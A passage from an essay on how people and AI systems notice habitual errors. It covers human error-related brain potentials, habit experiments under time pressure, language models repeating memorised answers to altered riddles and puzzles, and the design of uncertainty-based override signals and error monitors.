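An error can also produce conflict without the person noticing anything. Researchers often study unnoticed errors with the antisaccade task, in which a spot appears on one side and people have to look toward the other. People have a strong tendency to look at anything that suddenly appears, so they often look the wrong way.

In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people looked the wrong way on 27.5 percent of trials and noticed only about half of these errors. They corrected 93.1 percent of the unnoticed errors by immediately moving their eyes to the right place, compared with only 63.5 percent of the errors they noticed. People may have missed errors partly because they corrected them so quickly that their eyes spent little time in the wrong place.

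These unnoticed errors probably still produced conflict. To correct their gaze, people had to activate the right response soon after the wrong one, so the two probably overlapped.

According to *Error awareness and the insula*, early experiments, including one by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues in 2001, suggested that the error-related negativity (ERN) follows errors whether or not people notice them. A later brain potential, the error positivity (Pe), followed only errors people noticed. It appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake and is strongest further back on the scalp than the ERN.

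An ERN without awareness supports conflict monitoring in one way. The theory proposes a simple mechanism with no inner observer, and such a mechanism should be able to respond to errors that the person does not notice.

The same finding is a problem for the idea that people use conflict to recognise their mistakes. Yeung and colleagues simulated a detector that did this accurately, but if the ERN measures conflict and is equally large after noticed and unnoticed errors, something else must determine which errors people notice. Conflict should also make people more careful after an error whether or not they notice it, but *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* cites evidence linking slowing down after a mistake to the Pe.

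Some later studies, including another antisaccade study and several with masked or degraded images, found a smaller ERN after unnoticed errors than after noticed ones. Others found no difference, and *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* describes the relationship between the ERN and awareness as "not unequivocal".

These results could be compatible if noticing an error is a gradual decision. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, propose that people notice an error once they have gathered enough evidence of it, and that the Pe reflects the amount of evidence. Conflict could then contribute to awareness without determining it.

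All these studies depend on people reporting their own errors, as Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* A person who suspects an error but does not report it is therefore counted as unaware, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Noticing an error without an ERN

A closer parallel to the silent case requires errors for which people do not know the right response. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) produced such errors in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, using a flanker task with three response buttons. The flankers always belonged to a different button from the middle letter, and participants knew that pressing the flankers' button was always wrong.

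On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern appeared in place of the middle letter, so people had to guess. If they pressed the flankers' button, they could tell they had made an error, but not which of the other two buttons was right.

Of the 33 participants, 21 were good at detecting these errors, reporting 81.6 percent of them, almost as many as when the middle letter was visible (84.0 percent). The errors they reported produced a clear Pe but no reliable ERN. In the ERN, the voltage differed from that for correct responses by only 0.08 microvolts, compared with 1.25 for the same kind of error when the letter was visible.

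The conflict theory predicts the missing ERN, because no correct response was available to compete with the wrong one. The result also fits theories in which the brain compares a response with the correct one. Under either explanation, people made an error without producing an ERN, and they recognised it using a rule they had learned beforehand.

The evidence that the ERN was completely absent is less secure. No response could be correct when there was no middle letter, so Dumsky and colleagues compared these errors with correct responses from trials on which the letter was visible for 133 milliseconds. When they instead used trials on which it was visible for 250 milliseconds, they found a small but significant difference of 0.55 microvolts, which they attributed to the longer viewing time. The analysis also excluded the other 12 participants, who had learned the same rule but detected fewer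 than 40 percent of these errors.

### Signs of trouble before an error

Even when an error produces no conflict, the person's state beforehand might help predict it. In 2008 Eichele and colleagues scanned people during a flanker task and found that brain activity began to change about 30 seconds before a mistake. Activity increased in the default network, a group of areas that are usually less active when people concentrate on a task, and decreased in areas involved in maintaining effort. A gradual loss of control after easy trials could cause these changes, but so could boredom or tiredness.

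Other studies give mixed results. In the go/no-go task in *Neural Activity Changes Associated with Impulsive Responding*, people tended to respond faster before pressing by mistake, but activity in the brain areas linked to response speed was not significantly lower before these errors. Earlier studies that did find lower activity used tasks with more frequent conflict, which may explain the difference.

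Default network activity is not a reliable warning sign either. In *Ongoing Activity in Temporally Coherent Networks Predicts Intra-Subject Fluctuation of Response Time*, this activity before a trial did not predict how fast people would respond. In *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task*, Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues (2017) even linked it to better performance.

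At best, these signs show that a person is more likely than usual to make a mistake. They do not show which habit is wrong, and the driver could be just as absent-minded on a morning when the road is open.

### Habits that appear under time pressure

For a fraction of a second, a person who knows the right response may still have only the habitual one ready. Hardwick (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, Hardwick swapped the keys for two of the letters. People needed an average of 44 trials to learn the new pairings, hardly more than the 40 they needed after minimal practice, so the extra practice seemed to have created no habit.

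The next test controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one.

During the first 0.3 seconds in which people could respond accurately, old-key errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. During the next 0.3 seconds, the difference was only 7 points.

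Hardwick explained the results with a model in which the habitual response is ready first and the correct response later replaces it. In this model, people make whichever response is ready when they start to move. The model fit the data from 17 of the 22 participants better than a version without a habit.

A monitor that measured conflict only between responses that were ready to carry out would detect nothing before the replacement, because only one response is ready at a time. But the model also assumes that the brain prepares both responses in parallel, so they could conflict at an earlier stage. Hardwick did not measure conflict or record brain activity, so the experiment cannot show whether they do.

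Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made even more old-key errors under time pressure. They did not take reliably longer to prepare the new response, so the habit had not clearly become harder to override. According to the model, they made more errors because the habitual response was ready sooner, which left more time to act on it.

Practice can slow people's responses even when they choose correctly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people with more training took longer to give a new correct response. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* reports similar delays under time pressure. The delays suggest that the old and new responses compete once both are active.

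Time pressure might also explain why researchers had struggled to create habits. In one of the five unsuccessful experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their left or right wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

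Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with Hardwick's 4,000. Hardwick also points out that the students only had to do nothing, while the people in his experiment had to replace one action with another. The students might have prepared the habitual response but not carried it out.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly. Two groups of nearly 30 people practised for six days, learning whether to phone each of four organisations or cycle there to earn a reward. For one group, the correct response to two organisations then switched. For the other group, one of the rewards lost its value, so people had to stop responding to the organisations that provided it. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

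In the group with changed responses, old responses fell by 19 percentage points as preparation time increased from 0.2–0.5 to 0.5–0.8 seconds. In the group with the worthless reward, unwanted responses increased slightly, partly because two people did the opposite of what they were told. Even with the least time, people held back on about 83 percent of these trials. A small effect of time pressure appeared only after Rafei and colleagues corrected for people's tendency to respond less often when rushed.

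Time pressure therefore reveals the habit of choosing an old action more clearly than the habit of acting when no action is needed. Between the first and last sessions, people's knowledge of which organisation provided which reward fell from 93 to 79 percent. Those who remembered less tended to make more unwanted responses, even though Rafei and colleagues had refreshed everyone's memory before the test. Some of these apparent habits may have come from people not knowing that the action no longer led to anything worthwhile.

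### Ways to catch a silent error

If the situation does not activate the right response, a person can choose a cue in advance that will. A driver who has heard about the roadworks could decide to turn off after passing a particular church. Seeing the church then activates the turn, which can compete with the habit of going straight on. Similarly, many London crossings have "LOOK RIGHT" painted on the road for visitors who would otherwise look left.

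Laboratory evidence for this kind of preparation is moderate. Keeping a line length in mind reduced mistaken presses in the experiment by Curley and colleagues. Dumsky and colleagues showed that people can use a rule learned in advance to detect an error without an ERN, but more than a third of their participants made little use of the rule. Both groups of researchers told participants what to look for. Outside the laboratory, people have to know in advance where the habit will fail, and they can forget the plan, as the driver on the way to the fish store did.

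Checking the outcome does not require this knowledge. Sellen's diaries give strong evidence that people catch many errors this way, but often too late to prevent them.

Researchers who test for habits often deliberately remove this check. Rafei and colleagues showed a question mark in place of the reward, and the students with the foot pedals received no shocks during the test, so neither group could learn from the results. These experiments probably overestimate how long a habit would last if people could see its results.

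Another person can also notice the error. Sellen's diaries and the hospital study of nurses show that this happens, but not how often the warning comes early enough. Experiments give good evidence that people can use such information when they have time, as Hardwick's participants did. A passenger who sees the closed road on a map therefore needs to speak well before the junction.

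## Do AI models let habits override instructions?

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next piece and outputs one of the likelier ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, to make its training text more probable. The closest thing a model has to a habit is therefore a continuation that training has made likely.

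*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes human habits as default actions "shaped by frequency or practice". A phrase that appears often in a model's training text likewise becomes the model's default.

People and models differ in timing, however. In people, the habitual response is often ready first, so a short delay can be enough to avoid it. A model that answers directly has no such delay, and researchers measure its accuracy or the probabilities it assigns to answers instead of its reaction time. Many newer models can write out reasoning before they answer, which is the closest equivalent to giving a person longer to prepare.

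A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so any change in its behaviour from one question to the next must come from the text or images it has already received or produced. Models also learn to follow instructions through training, so a wrong answer may mean that a habit overrode the instruction or that the model misinterpreted the task.

### Naming colours

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Their Stroop task used a written colour label instead of coloured ink.

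| | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict | Answered with the word itself, with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The human figures come from an earlier study with coloured words, and nobody tested people on the text version. The models had no time limit, which should have made the task easier for them. But the text version gives the colour as a written label, so the task no longer sets reading against naming colours, and some models may have confused which of the two words to report. Nearly all the models did better than chance on congruent trials, but as Hou and colleagues point out, a model could do that by reading the wrong word every time, because the two words match on those trials.

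In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict reduced accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points more than in people, and the uncertainty interval included zero. These models answered with the word itself 8.9 points more often than people did. Across all 54 models, interference declined with size, but the decline was not statistically reliable. Only three of the models wrote out reasoning before they answered, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, which include the strongest ones.

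In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The tests were Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Conflict reduced average accuracy from 85.2 to 56.7 percent. In harder versions with a second source of conflict, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 29.7 percent.

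"Computation" in the title means the number of parameters, not time spent reasoning. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, the largest models did about as well with conflict as without it. On the harder versions, small models guessed, while larger ones did better than chance without conflict and worse than chance with it. The larger models processed the pictures well enough for the wrong cue to mislead them.

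Wang and colleagues compare this pattern with Hardwick's experiment, in which people moved from guessing to habitual errors to correct responses as they got more time to prepare. But each person goes through these stages within about a second, whereas a small and a large model are separate systems that may also differ in their training and in how well they recognise colours. The comparison therefore does not show that any one model resolves conflict by computing for longer.

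A model may also follow the instruction at first and then stop following it. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that models did worse at the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. According to EurekAlert!'s figures from the published version of the study, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, named 91 percent of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 percent in lists of 10 and 15 percent in lists of 40. Results were similar for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which are newer but no longer current. People can keep naming colours through long lists.

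This looks like the kind of lapse Norman and Shallice describe, in which a habit takes over because support for the intended action has weakened. But a long list also makes it harder to keep track of which word comes next, which could explain some of the errors.

### One conflict after another

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models for something like the human congruency sequence effect. Each image contained two colour words in coloured letters, with no colours in common between them, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. When the second word conflicted with its ink, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted. The exception, a model with 72 billion parameters, got every answer right, so the task was probably too easy for it to show an effect.

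Hu then examined one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, with a tool that separates its internal activity into many features. One group of features was more active when both words conflicted with their ink than when only the second did. Removing this group had little effect when the second word matched its ink, but greatly increased errors when the second word conflicted with it.

| First word | Errors on a conflicting second word | Errors after removing the features |
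|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The features evidently help the model avoid reading the word, but they do not seem to be the main source of the adaptation. Even without them, the model made far fewer errors after an incongruent word than after a congruent one.

Hu's features are also poor candidates for a conflict monitor. In the human scans, the anterior cingulate cortex was less active on the second of two incongruent trials, whereas Hu's features were more active when both words in an image conflicted. Hu selected them for this difference, and an image with two conflicting words contains more conflict, so the features' activity does not show whether they measure conflict, respond to it or do something else.

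Hu also doubts that the behaviour is conflict adaptation, because a conflicting word may only make the task clearer. If the first word is RED in red letters, the answer "red" is correct whether the model names the ink or reads the word. But if the word is RED in blue letters and the model answers "blue", its answer adds an example of naming the ink to the text it continues from. The model could follow this example without measuring conflict.

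Researchers could test this by putting several solved examples before every image, so that the task was equally clear in both conditions. Until someone rules out the simpler explanation, the experiment shows behaviour that resembles people's but does not show conflict monitoring.

### When a familiar word gets a new meaning

A habit can also interfere without changing the answer. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave models temporary definitions, such as a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest", and asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang then compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", a word normally associated with "doctor". A control version replaced "doctor" with a vaguer word, such as "class".

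In one small model, "forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control version, but only about 3,000 times as probable when the word was "doctor". The model would almost certainly still have picked "forest" over "hospital", so an accuracy test would have missed the interference. Similarly, interference can slow people down when they name an ink colour, even if they name it correctly.

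All 11 models that Wang tested showed interference on average. It reduced the advantage of the new meaning by a factor of about 4 to 15, and larger models tended to show less of it. Interference was also greater when a model started with a stronger preference for the familiar associate, as we would expect of a habit. This did not hold when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, as in "small means big".

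In five of the smaller models, Wang tried to undo the interference on these opposites. Copying internal activity from the control version at three key words restored nearly all of the advantage the new meaning had lost. When Wang instead took the activity for the new meaning from an unrelated question, the familiar associate became less likely, but the correct word lost even more support. Weakening the habit was not enough to restore the advantage, because the model also had to keep its support for the correct word.

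### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain. A model that still answers with the horse has made something very like a capture error, because the altered riddle is similar enough to the original to trigger the familiar answer.

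In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs, each with a real riddle and an altered version, and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without letting them reason first. The models solved 84.9 percent of the real riddles but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

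Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model had memorised the riddles, by giving it the first 40 percent of each one and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is the best evidence here that the errors come from something like habit. Botvinick and Plaut's network behaved similarly, adding cream to tea more often after extra training on making coffee.

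The 100 people in the study showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. Most of them had no familiar answer to override, so the result doesn't show that people are better at overriding one than AI models. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and these made up only 8 of the 600 answers. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart.

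Models have made the same kind of error on longer problems. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the memorised solution.

Reasoning before answering does not always prevent habit from overriding instructions. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models that reasoned first still gave the original solution to an altered puzzle about a fifth of the time. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered competition mathematics problems as well as puzzles, and found that reasoning models often replaced a condition in the question with a more familiar one.

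A small detail in a medical case can make the most familiar diagnosis wrong. *MedEinst* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9 percent of the time when such a detail ruled it out, and that larger models were no better than smaller ones at avoiding this error.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, found a clearer benefit from better models. They took a set of atmospheric-science problems and changed one condition in each so that the standard method no longer worked. They counted a failure only if the model had solved the original problem, which showed that it could use the standard method. Failure rates ranged from 3 to 36 percent across nine model set-ups, and weaker models failed more often. Every model did better with reasoning turned on.

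Ran and colleagues had also calculated in advance the wrong number that the standard method would give. In the clearest case, seven of the nine set-ups gave exactly that number. Random arithmetic mistakes would not produce such agreement, so the models had almost certainly applied the standard method unchanged.

### How the strongest current models do

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each had caused an error in at least one earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best.

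| Model | Correct on a single try | All four variants correct, four times each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Most of the remaining errors concerned what was in a picture. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1 percent of all answers, but the rate for altered puzzles alone must be higher because many questions had no familiar version. An AI judge assigned these causes, and Kelly and colleagues call the percentages approximate. People sometimes accept false premises too. Three of four human testers named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

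Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the same model reasoned, which tests the effect of extra computation better than comparing models of different sizes. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, some of which require a model to suppress its natural output. On questions about pictures, the score rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent.

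The strongest models therefore seldom give a familiar answer to a changed question when they have time to reason. They are still less reliable when they must be right every time. None of the studies of altered riddles and puzzles above tested the models in this table.

### Do models detect the misfit?

A model might avoid a habitual answer because it has worked out the right one, without detecting anything wrong with the habit. Ran and colleagues found that reasoning reduced errors but did not lead models to check whether the usual method still applied.

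A model's own rating of a problem's difficulty may not help either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam in which some problems contained a red herring that left the correct answer unchanged. The red herrings lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned first. Yet the models rated these problems as, if anything, easier than the original versions. A monitor that relied on these ratings would have reduced control when the model needed more, although a red herring is not a habit.

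Small models can become more likely to repeat an error after being told about it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. After a command failed, the models became more likely to send the same command again, and a second failure strengthened the effect. Rewording the error message made almost no difference. Replacing the failed command with a description of what had gone wrong eliminated exact repeats when the models always chose their most probable output.

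People usually become slower and more careful after a mistake. The small models, however, became more likely to repeat the words of a failed command because it was still in their input. Similarly, one of Norman's informants, who had recently been playing cards, counted "Jack, Queen, King" after ten.

A model's internal probabilities may be a better guide to its errors than the confidence it states. When Hou and colleagues asked models two-choice general knowledge questions, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did (0.57 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the 41 models for which they could best measure it, the probability of the chosen answer did slightly better than people's confidence, at 0.76. But these questions involved no misleading habit. If a model has memorised a riddle well enough, the old answer will have a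 high probability even when a changed detail has made it wrong.

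## What should an artificial override signal measure?

An override signal is a measured quantity that causes a system to interrupt or weaken its default response. A designer has to decide what to measure, whether to measure it before or after the system acts, what the signal should change, and how long the change should last. Norman and Shallice were most specific about the change, which they described as a temporary bias on the competition between schemas. Conflict monitoring theory suggests measuring the conflict between competing responses, and engineers have borrowed from both theories.

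### A robot with a supervisor

A simulated robot from 2004 implemented Norman and Shallice's theory in a network of about 700 artificial neurons. It found food by smell, picked it up and carried it home. One part of the network did the contention scheduling, choosing which behaviour controlled the wheels and gripper. A supervisor held the planned sequence of behaviours and compared it with what the robot was doing. If the two differed, it strengthened the planned behaviour and weakened the others. This only biased the choice, so collision avoidance could still take control if it was strongly activated.

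The designers put down more food while the robot was carrying some home. The new food triggered a turn toward it, but the supervisor suppressed the turn within about a tenth of a second.

They then damaged the supervisor in two ways. When they blocked its output, it still registered the mismatch, but the robot went for the new food anyway, much like the person who pulled out a wallet at the library turnstile. In the other test, they let the supervisor detect the wrong behaviour only once it had reached the wheels. Each time the supervisor suppressed the turn, it could no longer detect the turn and stopped suppressing it, so the turn came back and the robot moved slowly and haltingly.

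An override signal that measures only the visible action disappears as soon as it suppresses that action. To avoid this, the system can also measure the underlying tendency to act, or keep suppressing the action for a while after the signal disappears.

The robot detected actions that did not fit by comparing them with a plan, as in Norman's account of slips. The designers had to supply the plan because the network could not make one. The supervisor would have enforced the plan even if it had been wrong. *Executive Attention, Task Selection and Attention-based Learning* describes a later version that could also learn.

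### Switching between habit and planning

A robot without a ready-made plan can learn from rewards. Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues (2020), in *How to reduce computation time while sparing performance during robot navigation?*, had a wheeled robot look for a reward in an arena of 2.6 by 9.5 metres. Its habit system stored a value for each of eight directions at each place. Its planning system learned which moves led where and searched ahead. A controller usually chose the system with the higher score:

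score = −(entropy + κ × computing time)

Entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the possible actions:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The habit system's entropy, *H*, is 0 bits if one action is certain and 3 bits if all eight are equally likely. The weight κ is *e*^(−7*H*). It equals 1 when the habit is certain and about 0.001 when *H* is 1 bit, so the robot saves computing time only once it has a firm habit.

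In 100 simulated runs, the robot mostly planned after it first found the reward, then shifted to habit after about 800 actions. After 1,600 actions, the researchers moved the reward. The robot explored, found the new place, planned again and eventually formed a new habit. It collected about as much reward as a robot that always planned, but used 500 seconds of computing instead of 1,750. A physical robot went through the same phases in ten runs, though it collected less reward and needed more computing than the simulated one.

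The score does not respond to the move. The habit of going to the old place is still firm, so its entropy is low. It can weaken only once the robot arrives there and finds no reward, just as the driver learns about the closed road at the barrier.

### Entropy and conflict energy

Entropy and conflict energy both rise when a system has more than one active option, but they rank situations differently. The table uses invented activations and connections of −1. Entropy is calculated from each activation's share of the total. The last column multiplies entropy by the average activation, and this product, according to Botvinick and colleagues, was Berlyne's own measure of conflict.

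| Situation | Activations | Energy | Entropy (bits) | Berlyne's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong rivals | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two weak rivals | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Eight weak options | 0.1 each | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Confident default, right or wrong | 0.8, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Energy is highest for two strong rivals, and entropy is highest for eight weak options. These situations call for different responses, because a system with two strong rivals may only need a reminder of its goal, while one with eight weak options probably lacks information. A confident default scores low on all three measures even when it is wrong.

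This distinction is harder to draw in language models because their output probabilities always add up to 1, so they do not show how strongly the model supports any option in absolute terms. If we put these probabilities into the energy formula in place of activations, two equal options score 0.5 and eight equal options score 0.875. Energy then ranks the two cases in the same order as entropy.

High entropy can also be harmless. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, its sampled movements may differ even though nothing is wrong. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty within one chosen movement, instead of comparing several, to avoid such false alarms. Another approach is to train two robot controllers separately and measure how much they disagree. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty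 for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) distinguishes this disagreement from the entropy of a single controller, which mainly reflects the spread of its own predictions.

### Calling for more computation

Several recent systems use uncertainty to decide when to compute for longer. In *EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits its text into two continuations whenever its uncertainty about the next token (piece of text), measured as entropy, passes a threshold. For one small model, problems with higher entropy peaks had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.55). Compared with always writing many full answers, the method used up to 64 percent fewer tokens and solved up to 12 percent more problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would still need a way to identify the correct answer.

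Agreement among samples can serve the same purpose before an agent acts. *VLA-ATTC* (2026) has a robot generate two movements and deliberate if they differ too much. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) had a small language model propose each action twice. The agent acted if the proposals matched. Otherwise, it sampled up to six more and took the most common.

On 50 school mathematics problems, this agent was as accurate as one that always drew eight samples (84 percent), but drew only 3.6 on average. On 30 household tasks, it used 16 samples per task instead of 47. It succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, the same rate as an agent that drew one sample per step and used 6 per task. Low agreement was more common in tasks that failed, so the signal carried information about difficulty, but drawing more samples from the same weak model did not help with the difficult steps.

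A system can also estimate directly what more computation would gain. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, treat a language model's quick answer as a prepotent response. Before the system releases it, a controller looks at the question, the answer and signs such as the model's confidence. It calls a slower reasoning model if

expected gain in quality − λ × expected cost ≥ threshold

This is close to the expected value of control. The controller learned to estimate the gain from problems that both models had already answered.

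He and Feng tested the system on 5,000 mathematics problems. It chose 410 answers to replace, and they compared it with simpler ways of choosing the same number. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| How the system chose | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 0 | 0 | 47.90% |
| At random | 55 | 112 | 46.76% |
| Smallest gap between the top two options | 47 | 50 | 47.84% |
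| Lowest average probability | 87 | 71 | 48.22% |
| Expected gain minus cost | 111 | 60 | 48.92% |

The gap between the top two options is the closest of these to a measure of conflict, but using it found fewer fixable errors than choosing at random. Expected gain worked best, but nearly three quarters of the calls to the slow model still fixed nothing, and about one in seven replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The average length of output rose from about 5 pieces of text to 519. Both models were small, and a better slow model would presumably replace fewer right answers with wrong ones.

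### Errors that a model repeats

A confident wrong default is hard to detect from a model's uncertainty. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors the model repeated every time from errors that varied. They then tested how well detectors could tell each kind from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

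For one model answering science questions, entropy across the samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on errors that the model repeated. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so entropy may miss a larger share of their errors. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.73 on the repeated errors, and adding a second model's internal activity raised this to 0.83. The second model helps because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. A larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that one model consistently got wrong.

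Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, also bring in other models, but only when a model's answer partway through its reasoning differs from its final one. On those questions, about 17 percent of the total, three different models answered without seeing either of the first model's answers. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 70.8 to 73.8 percent for the smaller of two main models, and the method used 2.7 times the usual amount of text.

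When Shen and Yao replaced the three outside models with three more samples from the larger main model, the share of these disputes that ended with the right answer fell from 54 to 19 percent on one benchmark and from 55 to 25 percent on another. The model also judged its own answers poorly. It chose the later answer more than 95 percent of the time, and almost never chose the earlier one when only the earlier one was right.

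The trigger still depends on a change in the model's answer, so it misses errors that persist throughout the reasoning. On three benchmarks, when the larger model got a question wrong without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning 26 to 62 percent of the time.

A monitor that watches an agent's actions can catch some confident errors after the agent has started making them. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, ran a second language model alongside an agent to detect loops and drift. This reduced repetition by 52 to 62 percent on loop-prone tasks and required about 11 percent more computing. An agent that confidently repeats a failed command has low entropy, but the repetition is easy to see. Because the monitor can't detect a loop until some repetition has occurred, this approach is acceptable only if the actions do little harm or the agent can undo them.

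### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a habit is wrong for one step in 1,000, and a detector catches 90 percent of those steps but also fires on 2 percent of normal steps. Over 100,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 misfits and gives 1,998 false alarms on the 99,900 normal steps. Only about 4 percent of its 2,088 alarms are real.

The system has to intervene about 23 times to prevent one misfit from doing harm. Intervening on an alarm is therefore worthwhile only if an uncorrected misfit does more than about 23 times as much harm as an intervention. If each intervention is a ten-second pause, an uncorrected misfit would have to waste nearly four minutes to justify the pauses.

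| Change to the example | Real alarms | Harm avoided must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 23 |
| The detector catches every misfit | 4.8% | 21 |
| It fires on only 0.2% of normal steps | 31% | 3.2 |
| Misfits are ten times as common | 31% | 3.2 |
| An independent second check, with the same error rates, must confirm each alarm | 67% | 1.5 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth improves the result a great deal, while catching the last 10 percent of misfits has little effect. Adding a second check helps even more, although the two checks together catch only 81 of the 100 misfits. The calculation leaves out the resources the second check uses and assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. Two samples from the same model probably would share some mistakes, which is another reason to use a different model or a different kind of evidence.

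Raising the threshold lowers the share of alarms that are false only if the highest scores are also the most reliable. With a stricter threshold, He and Feng's system replaced 2.1 percent of answers instead of 8.2 percent and missed more errors, but the share of replacements that fixed an error stayed at about 27 percent. That share is low considering that more than half of the quick answers were wrong. In a setting where misfits are rare, most alarms from a similar detector would be false.

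### What the signal changes, and for how long

A system can tolerate more false alarms if its response to them causes little disruption. A weak signal may therefore justify slightly strengthening the current goal. Pausing or switching to slower reasoning requires stronger evidence, and interrupting a person requires even stronger evidence.

The right response also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that asks its user when an instruction is ambiguous and requests more training when it lacks the skill. Stopping would be safe in either case, but it wouldn't clarify the instruction or teach the robot the skill.

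An override signal can fade too fast or too slowly. Sethi's agent starts afresh at every step, so it has to keep detecting the same problem for as long as a habit stays wrong. In the rule that Botvinick and colleagues used, λ sets both how fast control builds up and how fast it fades, so control that fades slowly also builds up slowly. A robot that has nearly hit something needs a response that starts quickly and fades slowly, which requires a separate setting for each speed.

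Slow fading also prolongs the effect of a false alarm. One remedy is to limit the change to the situation that caused it, as Blais and colleagues did when they adjusted control separately for each colour in the Stroop task. A delivery robot that met a blocked corridor would then be more careful in that corridor and follow its habits as usual elsewhere.

### How far the human evidence reaches

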